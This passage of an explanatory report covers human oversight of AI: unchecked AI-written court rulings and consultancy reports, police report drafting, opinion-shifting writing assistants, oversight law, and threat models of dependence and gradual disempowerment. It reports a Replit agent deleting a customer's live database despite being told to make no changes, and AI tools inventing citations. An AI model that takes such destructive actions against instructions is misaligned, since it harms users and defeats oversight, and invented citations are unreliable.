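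Judges have also issued AI-written text without checking it. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors, including false quotations. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, said a law clerk had used Perplexity for an order that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. In both cases, staff had released the draft before the usual review. Judges have long let clerks draft their rulings, but they are supposed to read each one before it takes effect.

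In a written decision to continue a case against a child, a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent 2024 ruling, *R v J*, three times. She said she had meant a different case. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the court called this unsatisfactory but found it did not affect the outcome. The judges did not say where the citation came from, so AI may not have been involved. However, the Crown Prosecution Service had admitted in July to citing AI-invented cases in an extradition appeal.

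The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a 2025 report reviewing a system that automatically penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed in it that its staff had used GPT-4o, and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

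The government said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge saw this as part of the problem, because Deloitte had replaced some invented references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. If he is right, nobody had checked the claims against evidence, and adding real references afterwards did not fix that. Hale (2026) reports similar trouble with a KPMG report on AI the following year, in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*.

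### What happens to the first draft of a police report?

Axon, which makes body cameras for police, introduced a program called Draft One in 2024. It turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, with gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer edits the draft, confirms that it is accurate and submits it.

Some errors are easy to spot. In Utah, software that the Heber City police were testing wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. But a draft that attributes a threat to the wrong person in a noisy room would look normal. The officer may not remember who said it, and reading the draft could alter the memory. Someone could check the recording, but that would take up time the software is supposed to save. In a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, Adams and colleagues found that officers using Draft One did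 not write reports faster.

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep the first draft of each police report it wrote. An Axon manager had said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Without the first draft, a defence lawyer cannot tell whether the officer or the software chose a crucial phrase. A police department also cannot measure how often its officers correct the AI, which researchers were able to do for AI-written discharge summaries.

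A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to state in any report written partly or wholly with AI that AI was used, and to name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true. The police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. The signature alone would add little, since officers already had to vouch for their reports. The saved draft is more useful because a lawyer can compare it with both the recording and the final version.

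Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a Guardian report that a police officer in England used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim statement in an assault case. The officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in the case and asked for the "most tear-jerking" statement and one that would achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal let the four-year sentence stand, but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The officer decided the statement's purpose and the AI chose how to achieve it, although the statement was supposed to be the victim's own account.

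### Does an AI assistant change what the writer believes?

AI can also influence what a writer wants to say. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text and was set up to favour one side. These people were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without the assistant. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they agreed with that side.

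Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more than 2,500 people and on other issues, such as the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most people did not notice that it was biased. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why warnings might fail. Writers with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluated and built on the AI's. This resembles the anchoring that affects people who review an AI's decisions. A writer who knows the assistant is biased can reject a bad argument, but may never think of the arguments they would have come up with alone.

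The researchers biased these assistants on purpose and measured opinions straight afterwards, so the experiments do not show that ordinary assistants change people's views or that the changes last. But an assistant can steer writers without anyone intending it to. In a 2025 study of 118 people in India and the United States, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found that AI suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans, even about their own food and festivals. Writers might preserve some of their own ideas by noting their main points before they turn the assistant on, although making their own judgement first did not help participants in the heart-sound experiment.

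### Code is text that acts

A false sentence in a report does harm only if someone believes it, but faulty code can do harm as soon as a computer runs it. In July 2025 an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although the customer had told it to make no changes. The agent had written and run the commands itself, so nobody had a chance to review them.

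Most companies have a programmer approve new code before it goes into use. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code and that engineers approved it. Reviewers look for bugs, but they also check whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the program. In a 2015 paper on reviews at Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues wrote that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect.

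Reviewers also have to keep up with the amount of text AI produces. A study of programmers at Cisco found that they caught fewer defects when they read more than about 500 lines of code an hour. If an AI agent writes 5,000 lines a day, one reviewer reading at that speed would need ten hours to read them.

The evidence on defects in AI-written code is mixed and dates quickly. In December 2025 CodeRabbit compared 320 AI-assisted code changes with 150 written by people alone, and found about 1.7 times as many issues per change in the AI group. CodeRabbit sells code-review software, so it benefits from such a finding, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of changes. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, and estimated in March 2026 that they would reject about half. The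 AI systems in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

### Is editing a draft enough?

People often put their name to text that someone else drafted, such as a politician's speech or an executive's letter. An editor who removes a weak argument, adds a fact that only they know and corrects the conclusion can reasonably claim to have decided what the text says. AI drafts can also be better than what the person would have written. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which paragraph-length AI suggestions improved people's writing quality and productivity, while sentence-length suggestions did not improve quality. The writers who received whole paragraphs felt less ownership of the result, but that does not prove they had less control over it.

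A speechwriter, however, can tell the politician where a figure came from and may lose their job if it is false. An AI system can also give a source, but it may invent that too, so the editor has to look it up. Editing gives people real control over a text if they know the subject and have time to check the claims. Rollo probably knew enough law to check his, but he did not open the cases.

Software can do some of this checking better than people can. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. A program can look up a hundred citations in seconds, and would have caught the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. But it would have passed the 2002 decision in Rollo's brief, because that decision was real. Catching that error required comparing the decision with what the brief said about it.

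A language model can make that comparison too, and may do it more carefully than a hurried paralegal, but it can also make new mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues which found that legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search real documents before answering. Newer tools are probably more accurate. A lawyer could also use them only to flag doubtful passages, then read those passages in the original decisions. But some mistakes do not conflict with any record. Hicks notes that AI can produce arguments that subtly harm the client, and recognising one requires knowing what the client wants.

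The case for automatic checking is stronger with code, because a computer can run a program thousands of times and compare the results with the right answers. But someone has to decide what the right answers are. Suppose a shop wants to give a 10% discount on orders over £100, and the AI assumes that the £100 includes delivery. If the AI also writes the tests, it may make the same assumption there, and the program will pass. A shop manager who cannot read code could catch the mistake by writing down, before the AI starts, what a few sample orders should cost.

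## What does the law demand of human oversight, and does it deliver?

The Delaware court could penalise Richard Rollo because an existing rule specified what a lawyer's signature certifies. Few such rules existed for people who oversee loan decisions or hiring software, so lawmakers have had to write them. Some of these laws restrict decisions made without a person, so an organisation can avoid the restrictions by involving one. The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a person is involved, and lists what the overseer must be able to do.

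### When does a decision count as automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

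A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk confirm every refusal. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

A German case concerned who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret and said that lenders made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

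The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank generally would not have known how the score worked.

Under the ruling, what matters is how much the score influences the decision, whoever signs the refusal. This is close to the distinction between nominal and effective control. But the CJEU did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly relies on it enough, while one that approves a third of them after reading their files might not. The ruling did not ban credit scores, and it left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised them.

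Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act allows most such decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the result and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. British law is therefore more explicit than the GDPR about rubber-stamping, but it restricts automation much less.

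California's privacy regulator adopted more specific rules in 2025. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that makes significant decisions about people, such as those on jobs or housing, without such a reviewer must notify them beforehand, explain the result on request, and generally let them opt out or appeal to a human. Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, would have struggled to meet that standard. However, the rules exempt much of the medical and financial data that other laws cover.

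| Law | What it requires | Can a human reviewer take a decision outside the rule? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits automated decisions and usually lets people ask for human intervention | Yes, if the review is more than a token gesture | Since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Allows most automated decisions, with a right to human intervention | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Since February 2026 |
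| California's privacy rules | Notice, an explanation and usually an opt-out or appeal | Yes, if the reviewer understands, reviews and can change the decision | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Systems that people can oversee, and competent people to oversee them | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

Under the first three laws, a human reviewer can leave the customer worse off. If a computer alone refuses a customer, the customer can ask for a person to reconsider. If an employee has reviewed and confirmed the refusal, the customer may lose that right, because a human has supposedly made the decision. The customer can argue that the review was a formality, but usually can't find out how long it took or how often the employee disagrees with the system.

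### What must an overseer be able to do under the AI Act?

The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that score borrowers, rank job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text as amended in July 2026, developers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate, to:

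- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend the system and inform the regulator.

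These articles quite thoroughly cover two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed, causal power and epistemic access, but do much less about the other two, self-control and fitting intentions. "Support" could include enough time for each case, but the Act sets no minimum, and neither article stops an employer from rewarding overseers for speed.

The duty about automation bias is weaker than it looks, because an overseer can be aware of the tendency and still have it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating AI output critically, but still scored lower when some of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. Putting a warning about automation bias on the screen may help a developer comply with Article 14 without making anyone better at catching mistakes.

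For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it. The Act allows exceptions for the police and border authorities if the law considers this check disproportionate, although a false match could do great harm in their work.

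The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so an organisation cannot avoid the Act's high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. But the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out many systems that affect people's daily lives. It covers credit scoring but not software that detects financial fraud, so a customer whose account is frozen may not be protected by Article 14. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle rules.

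### Delayed rules and unfinished standards

The oversight rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment says that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. It also softens a separate duty on staff training, requiring organisations to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI instead of ensuring that staff know enough.

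A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had produced one such standard, on quality management. An international standard on human oversight was also unfinished in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

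The draft European standard on human oversight came out in August 2026. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses on how quickly a person has to react, how to test for automation bias, and what to do when nobody could intervene in time. These clauses deal with weaknesses in Article 14, since a stop button is of little use in a process that finishes in microseconds. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October, according to DIN.

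Testing oversight will be difficult even with a finished standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that nobody has clear criteria for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. A pass mark would have to account for both the system errors an overseer misses and the correct outputs they wrongly override.

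Official guidance is incomplete too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, help companies work out whether the rules cover them. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that advice on meeting the requirements will follow, and that none of the guidelines are binding. Some national authorities have already published their own guidance, including Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, which has a guide to Article 14.

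### Green's case against oversight rules

The researcher Ben Green thinks better guidance would not solve the main problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all three approaches assume people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, while most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably.

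His second objection is that these policies can do harm. If a government agency can answer complaints about a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, it has less reason to fix or abandon the algorithm. The agency and its supplier can also blame that official when something goes wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the choice of system can matter more than human review. From 2016, the government tried to identify welfare overpayments by spreading recipients' annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half. The calculation treated them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so they seemed to have hidden income while on benefits.

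The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor, reports that many employees issued Robodebt notices without proper review, partly because they had targets for how many to issue. More careful review could have spared some people, but it could not have made the debts lawful, because the government had no legal basis for raising them from averaged income alone.

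Green proposed two steps before an agency may adopt an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using any algorithm for the decision in question and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's proposal and approve or reject it. For a system that flags benefit fraud, the agency might test caseworkers on old cases with known answers, including some that the algorithm got wrong. If they caught few of the algorithm's errors, the agency could not count their review as a safeguard.

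This is a much better test than asking whether a reviewer has an override button, but a long approval process could keep a bad manual system in place when an automated one would do better. Human caseworkers make mistakes too, so the comparison should include how well the agency does without the algorithm. Caseworkers may also be more careful during a trial than they are a year later, so the agency would have to repeat the test. Green wrote about governments, and public approval would be harder to arrange for a bank's software, though a regulator could demand the same evidence.

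The EDPS largely agrees with Green. It warns against treating oversight as a safety net that justifies releasing a defective system. It also describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers changed the category in fewer than one in 100 cases.

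A low rate of changes to a system's recommendations does not prove that the reviewers were careless. The EDPS also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. If the system was right 95% of the time, perfect reviewers would have agreed with it just as often. An auditor has to know whether the police disagreed in the cases the system got wrong.

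An experiment on hiring and lending by the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals, provides more direct evidence. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. According to the EDPS, they were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. People may therefore not want to override a biased system even when they have full authority to do so.

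### What is the person there for?

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price identified nine roles a human may play. The person may correct mistakes, take over in an emergency, or give reasons that make a decision legitimate. They may also protect the dignity of the people affected, take responsibility, slow the process down, or help users deal with the system. Sometimes the person is there mainly to show that someone has done something about a problem, or to preserve a job.

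A person can be good at one of these jobs and useless at another. Someone who loses disability benefits may want to explain their situation to an official, and may have good reason to value that even if the official is no more accurate than the software. That official needs time to listen, but a person whose job is to catch errors may work better without meeting the applicant. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should decide which role they want the person to fill and then set requirements to match. Article 14 mostly concerns correcting and stopping the system, while the GDPR's right to give one's own view is more about dignity.

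This partly answers Green's critique, since a reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having for another reason. But it does not justify counting that reviewer as a safeguard against errors.

### The moral crumple zone

The person in the loop may also be there to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this role to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

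One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then made the accident worse by cutting the emergency water supply. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the misleading panel had contributed to their mistake.

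The prosecution after the Tempe crash fits the pattern. Investigators found failures at Uber, but only the operator, Vasquez, was convicted. Vasquez was partly at fault but may still have received more than a fair share of the blame.

Experiments suggest that ordinary people may assign blame in the same way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Jurors hear far more evidence than these participants did and do not always agree with them. The Miami jury, for example, found Tesla one-third responsible for the Key Largo crash.

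Elish's cases show how a moral crumple zone can arise, but not how common it is. Some people who sign for an AI system's work had ample opportunity to prevent the error. Rollo could have opened the decisions he cited, so holding him responsible gave other lawyers a good reason to open the decisions they cite. Penalising a nurse for missing one of hundreds of vague alerts would achieve much less.

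### Making the company responsible

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for the driving from the person in the car to a company. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive legally, and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, with nobody watching the road. Each authorised car must have a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives.

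While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can investigate or fine the company, order it to fix the fault, or suspend the authorisation. A company that hides safety information from the regulator may commit a crime. The person still has to insure the car and wear a seat belt. For cars that carry only passengers, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties.

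Requiring a car to be safe with nobody watching deals with Green's second objection, because the manufacturer cannot make up for weak software by promising that the driver will catch its mistakes. The company responsible for the car, unlike the driver, can also change the software.

Some of the old problem remains when the car asks the driver to take over. The driver's legal protection ends after a set transition period, even if they have only just worked out what is happening. A period that suits the average driver would leave the slowest ones legally responsible for a car they do not yet control. The Act also does not protect drivers who supervise Level 2 systems, or safety drivers in test cars, so someone in Vasquez's position could still face prosecution. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet tell how it will apply to a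 real crash.

### Have the rules changed anything?

Article 22 has helped some people challenge automated decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions. That October, another court ordered the company to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully.

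In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not properly explained why its software refused credit card applications. SCHUFA announced a simpler score that year, based on 12 criteria that consumers can check. The 2023 ruling probably added to the pressure on SCHUFA, but the company had been promising more transparency anyway.

These cases gave people explanations, which can help someone spot a wrong address or an old debt. The cases do not show that lenders now wrongly refuse fewer people. To find out, a researcher would need to compare similar lenders with and without effective review, and follow up on applicants whom lenders would have refused without that review.

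A rule can easily fail to reach the companies it was meant for when they decide for themselves whether it covers them, as evidence from New York City shows. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish a bias audit of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the rest may not have used such software, while others may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion to put it outside the law, and an outsider could not tell which.

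Regulators have had clearer effects when they could stop a system themselves. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, the company stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere. Poland abolished its system for sorting unemployed people in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis. In both cases, the authorities acted on the whole system instead of relying on staff to correct individual decisions.

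The AI Act's oversight rules have no results yet, but researchers could measure their effect by comparing hiring before and after the rules start in December 2027. Employers could record how often recruiters override hiring software in each period, and whether the people recruiters chose instead did well. The Act requires most deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short to judge how those hires turned out.

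## Could weak control over everyday AI systems lead to catastrophe?

California could order Waymo's cars off its freeways in November 2026 partly because passengers had other ways to travel. If driverless ambulances carried most of a city's emergency patients, the state would have the same legal power over them, but using it might cause deaths. Some researchers worry that many essential services will come to rely on AI this heavily, and that people will then be unable to stop a failure as it spreads.

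The argument has five steps:

1. Hospitals, banks, power companies and other essential services come to depend on AI.
2. Staff lose the skills and equipment they need to work without it, so switching it off costs more than tolerating its faults.
3. Many services use the same few models and cloud suppliers, so one fault or attack can hit them all at once.
4. People keep the legal power to stop these systems but can no longer use it in practice.
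5. A sudden failure or a slow loss of influence then does harm that society cannot undo.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a five-step chain does not support the whole chain. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would happen about 3% of the time. The paper also distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost any real say over their future. A disaster can kill many people without being any of these, provided society can recover.

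### When does switching off cost more than the fault?

An organisation has good reason to switch off a faulty system if the harm it does each day is greater than the extra daily cost of working without it. Suppose the software that assigns a hospital's beds develops a fault that does £20,000 of harm a day, and staff could do the job with phones and whiteboards for an extra £10,000 a day. The hospital should switch it off. Five years later, the staff who knew the old method have left, the hospital treats more patients, and working without the software would cost an extra £50,000 a day. If the same fault appears, the hospital should now leave the software running until someone repairs it. The hospital has lost control through a series of reasonable choices, without anyone deciding to give it up.

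Many people can still manage without AI for a day. When ChatGPT failed for many users for much of 10 June 2025, most of them could wait or switch to a rival chatbot. Companies have since handed more work to AI agents, so a similar failure would probably do more damage now.

Hospitals' reliance on older software shows what deeper dependence on AI could look like. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that tests blood samples for several London hospitals. Staff went back to paper, but the two worst-hit hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures. One of the trusts later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. A regulator withdrawing a faulty AI system from hospitals that relied on it as heavily would have to expect similar harm.

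There is less evidence that people are losing the skills they would need. The best-known sign is the drop in Polish doctors' unaided detection rates after they began using AI in colonoscopies, though the drop may have other causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by more than 100 independent experts, mentions "reliance drills" as one way for employers to find out whether staff rely too heavily on AI. A hospital could go further and work without its AI for one day a month, which would keep *c* low. But it would lose the benefits of AI on those days, and the experts note that people often use AI because it is convenient.

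Governments can take years to remove a technology even when they have the legal power to do so. In July 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to take equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks on security grounds, but gave them until the end of 2027. Ministers expected their restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by two to three years. Britain could wait because the equipment still worked and the threat lay in the future. Waiting seven years would be much harder if a fault were injuring people every day.

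### How one fault reaches many services

A shared AI supplier can make failures rarer for each customer but make the worst failures much more severe, because all its customers can fail at once. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system fails on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, all ten will almost never fail on the same day. If the hospitals all switch to a single supplier whose system fails on one day in 1,000, each will have a tenth as many failures, but about once every three years all ten will fail together, and none will be able to take another's patients.

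On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20, which crashed the computers. AI did not cause the fault. A bug in CrowdStrike's checks had let the update through, and the company sent it to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

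CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file. If that took 15 minutes per computer, the repairs took more than two million hours, or a week's work for about 53,000 people.

The crash caused by CrowdStrike's update disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. Tully and colleagues later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could examine. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up, while other American airlines recovered sooner from the same fault. Ten days after the update, the number of Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software was back to about 99% of its earlier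 level.

This incident is strong evidence for the third step, because the update reached fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers and still interrupted essential services in many countries within hours. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps, since engineers found the cause quickly and ordinary technicians could carry out the repair. Delta's experience also suggests that the damage depends heavily on how well each customer has prepared.

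A faulty AI model might be easier to repair. Most customers use the leading models over the internet, so the developer could restore an earlier version for everyone without anyone having to fix each computer in person. But some faults are less obvious than a crash. If an update made a model slightly worse at recommending drug doses, hospitals might take months to notice, and by then the model might have advised on millions of prescriptions.

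The most capable AI agents run through a small number of cloud providers, as Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Signals in the Noise*. A fault at one provider can spread widely. The October 2025 cloud outage, for example, left people unable to adjust their beds. Using several providers would only partly solve the problem if they all supplied the same model, because a flaw in how that model interprets news could still lead many trading firms to sell at once.

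### Could a sudden failure become irreversible?

An attacker can choose the worst moment to strike and try to destroy the backups. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. *Wired* reported that the shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, but only after finding the last intact copy of some essential data in Ghana, on a computer that a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

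Someone who took over a widely used AI agent could do similar damage with the access customers had already given it. No known attack has done this on a scale close to NotPetya's.

The damage would be permanent only if the attack or fault also destroyed the means of recovery. Engineers need phones to coordinate the restart of a power grid, phone networks need electricity, and both need deliveries of fuel and spare parts. If the same AI supplier ran all of these and failed, each repair might have to wait for another. Batteries, radios and staff who can work by hand would let repairs begin, so the argument depends heavily on the loss of these fallbacks. Neither CrowdStrike's update nor NotPetya came close to removing them everywhere.

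Sienicki and Sienicki add that people live in different places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group could survive and adapt. A shared failure that stopped hospitals, power and transport together could plausibly kill many people, but it is much harder to see how it alone would end civilisation.

A slow decline could make a sudden failure worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to catastrophe in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one critical event sets off a collapse. A country that had already lost its fallbacks and much of its trust in institutions would cope worse with an outage it could once have survived.

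### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any system breaking down or trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people's interests as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The second is that economies and governments cannot run without people, since companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

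Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending provide 80% of a government's revenue. A long general strike would cut off most of its money, so ministers have to take the strikers seriously. If AI replaced most workers and taxes on AI companies provided that 80% instead, a strike would threaten at most 20% of the revenue. Citizens could still vote, but ministers would have more to fear from the companies.

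Competition drives the change, because a company that insists on close human oversight of its AI will tend to be slower and more expensive than rivals that don't, and must copy them or lose business. Employers and students also stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, so fewer people can do the work and AI becomes more necessary. As AI companies grow richer from replacing workers, they can spend that wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, in opposition to voters who want to protect jobs.

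In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be richer than today but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the more extreme one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford basic necessities. Even brutal governments in the past needed people to work for them, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to keep people alive. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove this limit.

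These outcomes are predictions. The researchers who made them report that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, so the predicted shift away from human workers had not appeared in that measure when they wrote. The nearest historical test of the mechanism comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments rely less on taxing their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that such countries tended to be less democratic. But a 2011 study by Haber and Menaldo, which followed countries over much longer periods, found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people who have lost some of their economic importance, but no country has yet tried to do without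 most of its workers.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI could end wages, but argues that the income would go to the machines' human owners and that governments could tax anything the AI systems earned for themselves. On this view, power would pass to a small number of people, so humans would still hold it. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have strong reasons to protect their position, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. The essay estimates that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

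This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it should give most people little reassurance. The richest tenth of American households own roughly 90% of the shares that households hold, according to Federal Reserve data. Someone with no wages and no shares would depend on the generosity of those who had them.

Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. If an aligned system is one that protects everybody's interests, gradual disempowerment requires misalignment almost by definition. But if a system only has to do what its owner wants to count as aligned, gradual disempowerment could happen with every system working as intended. For example, an aligned system could help a company replace its staff and then lobby against taxes that would support them.

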